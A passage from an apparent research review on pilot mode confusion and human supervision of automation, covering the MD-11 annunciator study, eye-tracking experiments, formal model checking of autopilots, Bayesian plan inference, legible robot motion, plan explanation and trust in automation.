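At each stop, the pilots used a set of sliding paper scales to build the annunciation they expected to see next. They also filled in a quiz about where the speed and altitude targets came from and what the aircraft was doing. They answered it first for the current situation, at all but one of the stops, and then for the next event in the flight. The study's main text gives these scores:

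| Task | Baseline | Training | Training and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Current situation, all questions | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Current situation, what the aircraft is doing | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Next situation, all questions | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next situation, source of the altitude target | 64% | 79% | 96% |

The overall figure of 79 per cent reported for the baseline group on the next situation is almost certainly a mistake. The study's appendix gives that group an average of 14.67 correct answers out of 24, which is 61 per cent, and the results for the individual stops add up to the same total. The reported figure puts the baseline group ahead of the pilots who had the tutorial and only four points behind the display group. On the corrected figure, the display group leads the baseline group by 22 points.

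The percentages for the current situation are also wrong, though this matters less. They are based on eight stops, but the researchers scored this part of the quiz at only seven. Dividing by seven gives overall scores of 74, 80 and 92 per cent and leaves the groups in the same order.

The corrected figures also change how much of the improvement can be credited to the new display. In the quiz on the next situation, the baseline group scored 61 per cent, the training group 77 per cent and the display group 83 per cent. Pilots who had only the tutorial therefore showed most of the improvement. The two trained groups predicted what the aircraft would do and where its speed target would come from about equally well. The display group's advantage came almost entirely from the question about the altitude target.

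Even so, Feary and colleagues did not find that the training group did significantly better than the baseline group, though groups of nine are too small to rule out a real effect. The paper is inconsistent about whether the display group significantly outperformed the training group. The main text reports that it did on the task of building the next annunciation, but the appendix reports that it significantly outperformed only the baseline group. The researchers concluded that pilots need both the training and the display, but the experiment cannot establish this because nobody used the new display without the tutorial.

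### How fair the comparison was

When they built the next annunciation, pilots with the new display chose one behaviour name, while the others had to choose two control modes. To make the totals comparable, the researchers counted the display group's single choice twice. This lowered the group's score, because its pilots did worse on the names than on speed and altitude. Counting the choice once would raise the score from 91 to about 93 per cent. The larger problem, which Feary and colleagues acknowledge, is that choosing one fairly plain English name is easier than choosing two technical terms.

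About a third of the gap between the display and baseline groups on this task came from a single stop, in cruise at 31,000 feet, where only one of the nine baseline pilots predicted the next speed mode. At the first stop, the baseline group did better than the display group, whose pilots had just started using the new annunciator in flight.

The quiz about the current situation favoured the display group even more, because it used the new annunciator's behaviour names and the researchers left the displays on while the pilots answered. Pilots with the new annunciator could read the answer from it, while the others had to translate PITCH and IDLE into a name. The display group's high scores show that they could read the label, but are poor evidence that they understood the system better.

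Being able to read the answer can still be useful. At the "late descent" stop, eight of the nine display pilots correctly identified what the aircraft was doing, compared with five in the baseline group and four in the training group, even though the training group's tutorial had covered late descents the night before. At the "early descent" stop, all 18 trained pilots were right, whichever annunciator they had. Training was enough for the early descent but not for the late one, as one would expect if some of the old labels were more ambiguous than others. With nine pilots in each group, chance could also explain part of the difference.

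The display group was probably at a disadvantage because its pilots had less experience on the MD-11. They averaged 604 hours, compared with 1,022 in the training group and 1,672 in the baseline group. Feary and colleagues suggest that equally experienced pilots would have gained even more from the display. That is plausible, but pilots with fewer hours may also have been less attached to the old labels and quicker to adopt new ones.

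Most of the display group liked the new annunciator and wanted it on their aircraft. Unlike the old labels, it did not show whether the nose or the engines controlled the speed, and several missed that information. One warned that controlling speed with the nose can cause the tail to strike the runway, so pilots need to know when the system is doing it. Another felt surer about the phase of flight but not necessarily about the avionics.

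In the experiment, pilots who had both the tutorial and the new annunciator were better at describing and predicting what VNAV would do in a mostly routine flight. The reported scores do not show whether these pilots would be surprised less often or recover sooner, and they cover only fully automatic flight. Feary and colleagues wanted to test the display next in flights that mixed automatic and pilot-selected modes, which they thought gave pilots more trouble.

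### Whether pilots look, and what they take in

A new label helps only if pilots look at it, and one view of mode confusion is that they don't look enough. In 1998, the US airlines' trade association's main recommendation was that pilots deliberately scan the annunciator to check the active modes, and not just after selecting a new one. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes incidents that seem to support this advice. In one, a Boeing 737-700 flew through another aircraft's wake during a turn, and its autopilot dropped out of the mode that would have stopped the turn at the assigned heading. The cockpit displayed the change, but neither pilot noticed it until a controller intervened, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

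*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois to find out where pilots look. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, half of them captains, each flew a simulator for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera tracked their eyes. Controllers changed their route, altitude and speed so that the pilots had to re-engage VNAV several times. The experimenters also removed the glideslope indication, as in the 20-pilot experiment on the 737-300. Afterwards the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

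On three occasions the experimenters artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice. This is a good test of whether pilots watch the annunciator, but a less reliable test of whether they would notice a real mode change, which can also affect the aircraft's path or speed, giving the pilot another cue.

The results, published in 2007, supported much of the complaint about monitoring. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than they watched the automation's settings. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the system made by itself.

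But pilots also looked at mode labels without working out what the labels meant for the aircraft's behaviour, and looking more often would not have solved this. The researchers traced both kinds of failure partly to gaps in pilots' understanding of complex modes and to how little of the system's behaviour the cockpit showed.

While the team was still analysing its data, Mumaw argued that how pilots monitor the system depends on what they know about it. He said airlines mainly taught pilots how to operate the automation and needed to teach more about why a mode exists and when to use it. Boeing was preparing such material for airlines, starting with the vertical path on the 757 and 767.

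Eye-tracking can also make pilots' awareness look better or worse than it is. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 results to argue that a pilot can look straight at an indication without understanding it, and can also know something without having looked at its indicator. The 747 pilots might have inferred a mode from the aircraft's behaviour, so the test of their knowledge and the record of what they did in the simulator provide evidence that eye-tracking alone could not.

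Other researchers put more of the blame on the equipment. Peter Johnson and Rachid Hourizi of the University of Bath built a prototype flight computer to test their theory that misunderstandings arise because the autopilot communicates in a limited, low-level way, according to the 2006 news release *New system will improve interaction between autopilots and pilots*. In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration's review team had described the problems more broadly, as faults of the whole aviation system and not just isolated errors by people or machines, Learmount reported.

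Making mode changes more conspicuous does not seem enough. On Boeing aircraft a green box briefly surrounds a new mode label, but a 2004 paper by two Boeing researchers, which Rosenkrans quotes, reported that 30 to 40 per cent of changes went undetected. The paper also reported that some pilots wrongly believed VNAV always took its altitude targets from the flight plan.

### Redesigns that airlines did not get

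Designers had other ideas for making the automation easier to understand. In a 1996 report on an "integrated mode management interface", Hutchins criticised existing cockpits for showing every mode as a string of text. He traced this to a theory that people think by manipulating symbols, and proposed a graphical interface instead. Victor Riley, in *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (2000), wanted to build the controls and displays around what pilots already knew. He distinguished how much a system does from how hard it is to think about, which implies that designers can make it easier to understand without removing functions.

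Sherry and colleagues proposed several ways to simplify VNAV. One was to keep the VNAV button but add a small screen showing what pressing it would do and any changes the system made afterwards. Another was to add a separate button used only to capture and follow the calculated descent path. If the aircraft was not near the path, the pilot would use the simpler modes to bring it there, much as pilots already do when they intercept the glideslope.

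The separate button would remove a lot of complicated software, including the rules for late and early descents, but the pilot would have to make sure that the aircraft reached the path. The system would make fewer decisions that needed explaining. This is almost the opposite of the MD-11 approach, which left the automation's decisions unchanged and gave them clearer names.

Boeing developed a more radical design for a future aircraft. A typical airliner had about 25 modes, and Rosenkrans reports that the new design needed only seven. It also gave pilots a preview of targets they were about to enter, and made clearer whether the aircraft was following the programmed flight plan or a target the pilot had set directly. Its labels described the flight path in words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". Such labels are easy to understand but don't give a manoeuvre's purpose. "DESCEND" alone, for example,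 would not have distinguished the MD-11's two descents.

In 2006 the United States revised its design standard for autopilots and related systems for the first time since 1964, and harmonised it with the European one. Rosenkrans describes guidance that manufacturers should consider known sources of confusion, such as knobs that feel alike, and draw attention to certain mode changes, for example by boxing and flashing the label for ten seconds. These measures should mainly help pilots select the right mode and notice when it changes, but they do less to explain why the system has chosen it.

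In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) wrote that human factors researchers had understood the faults of autopilot interfaces for decades, and that a handful of redesigns had reduced or eliminated pilots' confusion. Yet the newest airliners still had much the same interfaces, and mode confusion was still contributing to accidents and incidents.

Mumaw blamed economics. Airlines save money when pilots can fly several versions of an aircraft under one qualification, called a common type rating. A new interface could jeopardize that common rating and require expensive retraining. It is also a risk for the manufacturer, because regulators have to approve it. A redesign that succeeds with pilots in a simulator can therefore still be a poor investment for the companies that would have to adopt it.

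The long service life of airliners adds to the difficulty. Mumaw told a conference in 2000 that, because of it, design changes had to reach aircraft already in production to affect safety. Sherry and colleagues thought that only training could help the pilots of aircraft already flying.

Mumaw's "Plan B" for getting around this was an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that airlines could add to existing cockpits without replacing the autopilot's controls or annunciator. It would show the automation's actual behaviour in simple graphics, and he designed it to answer two of Wiener's questions, about what the system is doing now and what it will do next. Pilots would have another display to watch, which is a real drawback given how seldom the 747 pilots looked at the automation's settings. A picture of the aircraft's future path might get more attention than a mode label because it relates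 to the speed and altitude that pilots already monitor.

NASA had by then tested several displays with similar aims. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, including Mumaw, studied one called "Automation Does What?" in a simulator (*Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, 2020). They used guided discussions and pilots' comments to compare it with a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787, and also collected eye-tracking and flight data. They still considered automation surprise and mode confusion prevalent in airline flying.

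An earlier NASA series, from 2016 to 2019, included a system that predicted the automation's upcoming mode changes and drew the aircraft's path for the next five minutes. This comes closer to displaying a plan than the MD-11 annunciator did, because it shows a sequence of future actions instead of only naming the current one. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues explain in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* that NASA counted a technology in the series as successful if it worked as intended in realistic simulated flights and pilots judged it usable and acceptable. A display could meet that standard without reducing how often its users were surprised.

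## Formal models of surprise and of inferring a plan, 2001 to 2017

A simulator trial can cover only a small fraction of the situations in which an autopilot might surprise its pilots. Some computer scientists therefore described both the autopilot and the pilot's idea of it mathematically, so that a program could check every combination of events. Roboticists later also used mathematics to model how someone watching a machine works out its goal.

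### Searching a design for surprises

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, treated a surprise as a mismatch between the operator's mental model and the system's actual behaviour. He described each as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. A program runs the two machines through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they no longer match.

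Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, tried this on the altitude-capture incident, in which a routine change of pitch mode cancelled a level-off. His simplified autopilot has two variables. One is the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold), and the other is whether the pilot has armed the capture function. When the aircraft gets near the selected altitude with capture armed, the system switches to altitude capture mode and disarms the function.

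The pilot's mental model is simpler. Once the pilot arms capture, the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude unless the pilot cancels. This leaves out altitude capture mode altogether, but Rushby did not count that as a mistake, because a good mental model omits details the pilot does not need. He required only that the two machines agree on whether the aircraft is going to level off:

pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is altitude capture)

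The program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks this rule:

| Event | Pitch mode afterwards | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a level-off? | Will it level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

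Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this problem by inspecting a formal description by hand. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. Rushby made that change, ran the program again, and found that the change had created a new surprise. If the pilot pressed altitude hold partway through a climb, the system would now cancel the capture. He fixed this too, and the program found another mismatch. A second press of the capture button during the level-off would disarm the function, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the system ignore the button during the level-off, and the program checked all seven states the design could reach and found no more mismatches.

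Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. In the repaired design, a light showing the setting prevented surprises, provided the pilot checked it before every action. Real pilots may not check it that reliably, since the 747 pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active. The model also leaves out time. In the original incident, the captain adjusted the vertical speed a tenth of a second after the system changed mode, too soon to have read any display. Leveson and Palmer's repair would have made that adjustment harmless, at least in the model.

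This kind of search can find where a design could surprise pilots, but it cannot measure how many pilots would be surprised. Rushby used a plausible mental model because nobody can inspect a pilot's directly. He also did not know whether his simplified autopilot matched the real one, and his method does not account for heavy demands on a pilot's attention. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined the search with simulation, aiming to find such surprises early in the design process.

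### Whether the display shows enough

Even a pilot who understands the autopilot perfectly can't predict its behaviour if the display omits essential information. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, proposed a mathematical way to check whether a display shows operators the information they need.

The display should let the operator predict the next state that matters to them, but it does not have to show every internal state. The test checks for two internal states that look the same on the display but respond differently to the same event. If the operator cannot tell them apart in some other way, such as by remembering an earlier action, training cannot solve the problem.

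For example, suppose the display on Rushby's autopilot showed only the pitch mode. "Vertical speed" would then cover two states, one with capture armed and one without. As the aircraft neared the selected altitude, it would begin to level off if capture was armed and keep climbing if it was not, so a pilot who had forgotten the setting could not tell which to expect. Showing whether capture was armed would fix this. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found an autopilot then in use whose pilots could not accurately predict the results of certain actions.

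Barshi, Degani and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the crashes of 2018 and 2019 in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. The 737 MAX has an electric motor that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose up or down. If the autopilot wrongly drives the nose down, the pilot can stop the motor by pulling back on the control column. But pulling back does not stop the motor when the command comes from MCAS, a system that Boeing added to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. A pilot who doesn't know which system is moving the stabiliser cannot predict what pulling back will do, although the designers could. The crew of the first aircraft to crash did not know that MCAS existed.

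Barshi and colleagues did this analysis after the accidents. It shows that a formal model can express the problem clearly, but it is weaker evidence that designers would have found the problem in advance, without knowing where to look.

Real pilots' mental models vary a great deal. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots to explain events in which a working autopilot had done something unexpected, and analysed 178 questionnaires. In one event, a controller assigned a lower altitude just as the aircraft began to capture a higher one. The pilot entered the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing without levelling off. Of the 89 pilots who received this question, 49 per cent gave only acceptable explanations and 42 per cent gave no acceptable ones.

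The pilots did much better on an aircraft that overshot the radio beam marking the line to the runway, which can also happen when a pilot flies by hand. 83 per cent of them explained it acceptably. They did worst on a VNAV descent that missed its altitude restrictions, which only 21 per cent explained acceptably. The cause was in calculations that the cockpit did not show. (The study's summary gives the range as 19 to 86 per cent, but those figures are numbers of pilots.) Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted who did well. The pilots were explaining behaviour they already knew had happened, and predicting it in flight would probably have been harder.

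### Inferring a plan by Bayes' rule

State machines suit questions about what a system can do next. An observer who is trying to work out its plan usually has to deal in probabilities, because one action may fit several plans. Bayes' rule gives the right way to update them:

P(plan | action) ∝ P(plan) × P(action | plan)

The observer multiplies the probability of each plan by the chance that someone following it would take the observed action, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

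Suppose a supervisor sees the automation turn aircraft A, which wants to climb from flight level 320 to 360. The supervisor considers three plans equally likely: to take A behind aircraft B and then climb it, to avoid a storm, or to give A a shorter route. Next, the automation has A climb, but only to 330. With some made-up likelihoods, the supervisor's beliefs change as follows:

| Plan | At first | Chance of the turn under this plan | After the turn | Chance of the climb to 330 under this plan | After the climb |
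|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass behind B, then climb | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Avoid a storm | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Take a shorter route | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.17 |

After the climb, for example, the products are 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45, 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Their sum is 0.575, and 0.45 divided by 0.575 is about 0.78.

The supervisor can now also predict the next action. If a further climb to 360 is certain under the first plan and has a 20 per cent chance under each of the others, its overall probability is 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22, or about 0.83.

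How much an action reveals about the plan depends on how much its likelihood differs between plans. If the climb to 330 had been equally likely under all three plans, their probabilities would have stayed at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A supervisor could then have confirmed that the climb was safe without learning anything about its purpose.

### Predictable and legible motion

A machine can choose actions that make its goal easier to infer. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

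When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand cup of two, the most direct reach is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the other cup. If the arm swings out to the right, an observer can tell sooner which cup it is heading for, but someone who already knew would find the detour odd.

Dragan and colleagues assumed that observers expect efficient motion. The most predictable path to a goal G is then the one with the lowest cost C, where cost might mean distance. For legibility, they modelled the observer's inference roughly like this:

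P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V(now, G) − V(start, G)])

V is the cost of the cheapest path from a given point to G. The expression in square brackets is therefore the effort the robot will have wasted if G is its goal, even if it moves perfectly from now on. A goal becomes less likely as the wasted effort grows. The legibility of a whole motion is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* as the motion unfolds:

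legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the motion, because an observer gains more from recognising the goal early.

Suppose the direct reach has so far wasted no effort if the robot's goal is the right-hand cup, and 1 unit if its goal is the left-hand cup. If both cups were equally likely at first, the probability that the right-hand cup is the goal is now 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. A wider swing might waste 0.2 units if the goal is the right-hand cup but 2 units if it is the left-hand cup, which raises the probability to 0.86. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how a slightly inefficient motion can be more informative.

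In experiments with people, Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, then tested how far a robot should exaggerate its motion. They limited how surprising the motion could become and showed the results to novice users. Greater exaggeration made the robot's goal significantly easier to infer within this limit, but motion beyond it confused people and left them less confident about the robot's intent.

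The formula does not account for that confusion. In the model, an observer can become more certain of the robot's goal as its motion gets stranger, as long as the motion would be even stranger for any other goal. People may instead suspect that the robot is doing something else or has gone wrong.

Dragan and Srinivasa later found that watching a robot move made its motion significantly more predictable to people, although how much this helped depended on how natural the motion was.

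Legible motion also seems to help people work with robots. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a 2015 study in which people had to act on their guess about a robot's goal. Legible motion made the collaboration more fluent, and people preferred it to motion that was merely efficient.

This is fairly direct evidence that revealing a goal through actions can help, but only for arm movements towards a few objects that everyone can see. A supervisor of air traffic automation has to interpret separate clearances whose goals are not visible. Persiani and Hellström extended the mathematics to plans made of separate steps. Their measure divides the lowest cost of any plan that reaches a goal by the lowest cost of any such plan that includes the observed actions. If these costs are 10 and 12.5, the ratio is 0.8. A lower ratio means the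 goal is less likely.

They tested this on standard planning problems, without human observers. More legible plans were generally less efficient, and some problems left much less room for legibility than others. They too needed a term in the formula to stop the program from sacrificing too much efficiency. In air traffic control, turning an aircraft further than necessary to make the plan obvious would use extra fuel and airspace, so it might be better to explain the plan instead.

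### Explaining a plan by correcting the observer

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) start from the idea that a good plan can look wrong to someone with a different picture of the situation. Explaining the plan in terms of the machine's own picture may not help, so the machine should find and correct the difference that matters, which they call model reconciliation.

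Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and crouching. The tucking action also lowers its body. An observer who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so the tucking looks like a wasted step. The observer needs only one correction to make sense of it, which is that the robot cannot move unless its arm is tucked.

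More formally, let π be the machine's plan, M the observer's model and M′ the model after the explanation. The explanation is complete if

cost of π in M′ = cost of the cheapest possible plan in M′

The program searches for the complete explanation that makes the fewest changes to M. The 737-300 crew who waited in vain for their descent to begin would have needed only one change, the fact that the cruise altitude in the computer was still 310.

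The smallest explanation can stop working when the observer learns more. Suppose Fetch's observer learns that the robot must also crouch before moving, but does not know that tucking lowers its body. The plan now appears to lack a crouching step. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stronger explanation that stays valid whatever else the observer learns about the machine's model. For Fetch, the explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking makes the robot crouch.

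They tested the method by randomly deleting facts from the observer's model in standard planning problems. In one set of problems, the observer's model differed from the machine's in ten ways, but one or two corrections were enough. In another, the models differed in five ways and the observer needed four or five corrections, so at most one could be left out. The search slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. For one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

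Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. They first asked 22 people to explain a robot's routes to a teammate whose map was out of date. Without a limit on length, most people marked every difference between the maps. When asked to use as little information as possible, most gave the kind of minimal explanation that the program searches for.

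Another 27 people played the robot's supervisor. Each saw 12 routes and earned points for judging correctly whether a route was the best available or merely workable. They could give up a few points to see corrections to their map. Those who did so mostly judged correctly.

Part of this result was easy to achieve, because after a complete explanation the right answer was always that the route was the best available. People also generally recognised when an explanation proved only that the route would work, which is more convincing evidence. But everyone knew that any disagreement could only be about the map, which is much simpler than a disagreement about how an autopilot works.

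A robot can also avoid explanations by choosing a plan that already makes sense given the person's map. In this study, such plans had an average cost of 16 units, against 5.5 for the robot's own best plans. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. That figure comes from only 40 cases, and the scoring encouraged caution, but it suggests that people do not always recognise a good plan even when they have all the facts, contrary to what the mathematics assumes.

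It also treats explanations of the same length as equally good. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a plan may have several smallest explanations, and users do not value them equally.

### Unknown goals, missing goals and mistaken machines

Bayesian inference of a plan works only if the right plan is on the observer's list. If the climb to 330 had been ten times less likely under each of the three plans, with chances of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, the final probabilities would still be 0.78, 0.04 and 0.17, because they are rescaled to sum to 1. The supervisor would be just as confident in the first plan, even though none of the plans explained the climb well.

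The warning is the drop in the total before rescaling, from 0.575 to 0.0575. A careful observer should therefore ask how surprising the action was under all the plans together, as well as which plan fits best. People may do this informally when they say that something looks odd.

The machine may also have no plan. An agent that picks one clearance at a time can produce the same turn and climb as an agent following a plan, and an observer who considers only plans will still infer a plan. Adding "no plan" to the explanations the observer considers helps only if the two agents would eventually behave differently, for instance when the aircraft should return to its route.

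*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) concerns robots that help users achieve their own goals, such as picking up a particular object. The robot has to infer the user's goal, so its motion should reveal which goal it has inferred and its confidence in that inference. The proposed design does this partly by varying how much control the robot takes.

Model reconciliation also assumes that the machine knows what the person believes. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, consider this unrealistic for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair, because users can't be expected to describe everything they believe. When a user asks a question, such as why the robot cannot pick up a cup, their system uses a language model to work out where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's records. *Explainable Planning for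 Hybrid Systems* (2026) mentions the alternative of finding an explanation that works for several possible user models. It also questions whether a plan has to be optimal before a machine can explain it.

The original method corrects only the person, but the machine may be wrong instead. If the wheelchair robot refuses to open a microwave because its records show the door is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system updates its records. Besch and colleagues tried this with the real robot and a simulated copy in everyday household tasks. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise lets the person and the robot correct each other, on the grounds that neither is likely to start with complete information.

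A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes an experiment on two-way correction between a person and a robot. It would compare their final beliefs with the facts and with each other. Both comparisons are useful because a person and a machine can come to share a mistake.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a larger experiment on plan explanations, with 131 people recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned 66 to a version that used a language model and 65 to a comparison version. Participants improved a plan step by step, could consult explanations as they worked, and earned a larger bonus for a better plan. The experiment tested whether explanations help people find a good plan, which is a different skill from predicting what a machine will do next. The researchers kept only participants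 who had used the explanations at least once, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have ignored them.

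## Trust and shared plans in supervisory control, 2004 to 2017

Supervisors seldom have time to work out everything an automated system is doing, so they have to decide how far to rely on it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust guides this decision when a system is too complex to understand completely. They defined trust as a person's attitude that the automation will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

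Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who overtrust a system rely on it when they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People who distrust a system may reject one that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did. Trust should also vary with the function and the situation, because an autopilot that holds a heading perfectly may still manage a descent badly.

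### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See identified three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation. The example of aircraft A and B crossing shows how much of each kind a supervisor can get by watching.

| Basis of trust | What it covers | What watching A and B can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does, and how reliably | Whether the aircraft stayed apart, now and on earlier occasions |
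| Process | How the automation works, and whether its method suits the situation | Hints, for example that it tends to turn the climbing aircraft |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended | Very little, for example not whether they meant it to handle storms |

People watching automation can therefore see its performance directly but have to infer the other two bases of trust. They do make such inferences. In an experiment by Lee and Neville Moray, participants rated their trust in a pasteurisation system on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in the system's performance mainly affected the performance ratings, but the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most. Seeing something go wrong apparently made people doubt how the system worked.

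None of the three is quite the same as a plan. Purpose in this theory means the designers' purpose, which stays the same from one flight to the next. A supervisor could know that the software exists to keep aircraft apart, and roughly how it searches for solutions, without knowing why aircraft A has stopped climbing at flight level 330. The process produces the plan for A in one situation, so that plan needs its own explanation.

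Lee and See cite research on close personal relationships in which trust was less fragile when people understood their partner's motives than when they relied only on the partner's record. This suggests that knowing the purpose of an action might make a supervisor's trust less fragile. But Lee and See warn against applying such findings directly to machines, whose only intentions are those their designers built in.

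### Distrusting a sound action and trusting a good run

A supervisor who does not know about aircraft A's planned second climb may take the stop at 330 for a mistake and clear A straight to 360, through B's level. Lee and See note that people can lose trust in automation that performs well if it does not behave as they expect. They describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, which people could learn to work around.

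This kind of distrust can last. Once supervisors take over, they no longer see what the automation would have done. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover when a system's reliability improves.

A run of good results can cause the opposite problem. If the automation's method fails in one situation in 50, a supervisor has about a two-thirds chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing 20 situations in a row without a failure. That record doesn't show which situation will be the exception, but a supervisor who knows how the automation plans might notice, for instance, that it never checks for a third aircraft at A's new level.

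People also tend to watch trusted automation less. In experiments that Lee and See review, participants monitored highly reliable automation. Those who had other tasks tended to miss its failures, while those who only had to monitor caught almost all of them. Researchers found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rare faults. In another experiment, participants who did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes were much better at detecting later failures.

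Lee and See suggest that trust and inattention may reinforce each other, because a supervisor who looks less often sees fewer faults. They also give Moray's alternative explanation, that looking less often at something that rarely fails is a sensible use of time. These experiments show that good performance by the automation can reduce monitoring. They don't test the rest of the argument, that knowing the automation's plan would restore monitoring, because they varied the workload and the automation but not what people knew about the plan.

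Knowing what a system is for can encourage overtrust. When Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of the automation's purpose, the operators trusted it highly before they had seen how well it worked. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew presumably knew where the ship was supposed to go, but they needed to find out that it was off course.

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows that a good record in one function may not carry over to another. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while running automatically with people monitoring it. It also engaged friendly forces, particularly in the second war, because it misclassified what it was tracking. An operator who knew that the plan was to shoot down an incoming missile would also have needed to know why the system had classified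 the object as a missile.

### Automation as a team member

Other researchers asked what people need from a partner. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, argue that joint activity depends on participants being able to predict one another's attitudes and actions. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, turn this into requirements for machines. One is mutual predictability, which requires the machine to model what its human partners intend and will do, and to make its own intentions and actions easy for them to interpret.

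Human partners often agree to work together without saying so, and use subtle signals to show that they are still taking part. Klein and colleagues thought that no automation that existed in 2004 or was expected soon could fully enter into such an agreement.

Making machines more capable may not help. Klein and colleagues point out that people readily hand tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms but are more reluctant to trust complex ones. They add that a more adaptable machine may be harder to predict. Software that replans A's route whenever the wind changes may control traffic better than software that follows a fixed rule, but the supervisor has to keep up with each new plan.

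Coordination requires predictability, but a predictable plan can still be a bad one. A supervisor might stop the automation because they correctly predict that it will turn A in front of B. Supervisors can also learn to predict what the automation usually does without understanding why, and their predictions may then fail when the situation changes.

### Choosing the plan and delegating the steps

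A supervisor who chooses the automation's plan does not have to infer it. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman proposed that people delegate to automation much as they delegate to human subordinates. They took the idea of a "playbook" from sports teams, where calling a play by name tells every player what to do.

This requires the supervisor and the automation to share a model of the task, arranged as a hierarchy of goals and smaller tasks. The supervisor can then delegate at different levels. In the crossing example, the supervisor might only ask the automation to get A to 360 safely, or might also choose the play "pass behind, then climb", or might set the heading as well. The automation fills in whatever the supervisor leaves open.

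A supervisor who calls the play "pass behind, then climb" will find the stop at 330 less puzzling. But one who asks only for A to reach 360 safely has delegated the plan as well as its steps, and still has to find out what that plan is. Choosing a play also takes time, and one of the available plays has to fit the situation.

Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning missions by uninhabited aircraft and illustrated it with a usage scenario. They expected delegation to improve performance while keeping the workload manageable. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, had already reported better performance with a delegation interface in experiments on supervising several robots. Better performance does not show that people understood the plan better, since an interface can also improve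 performance by making commands quicker to give.

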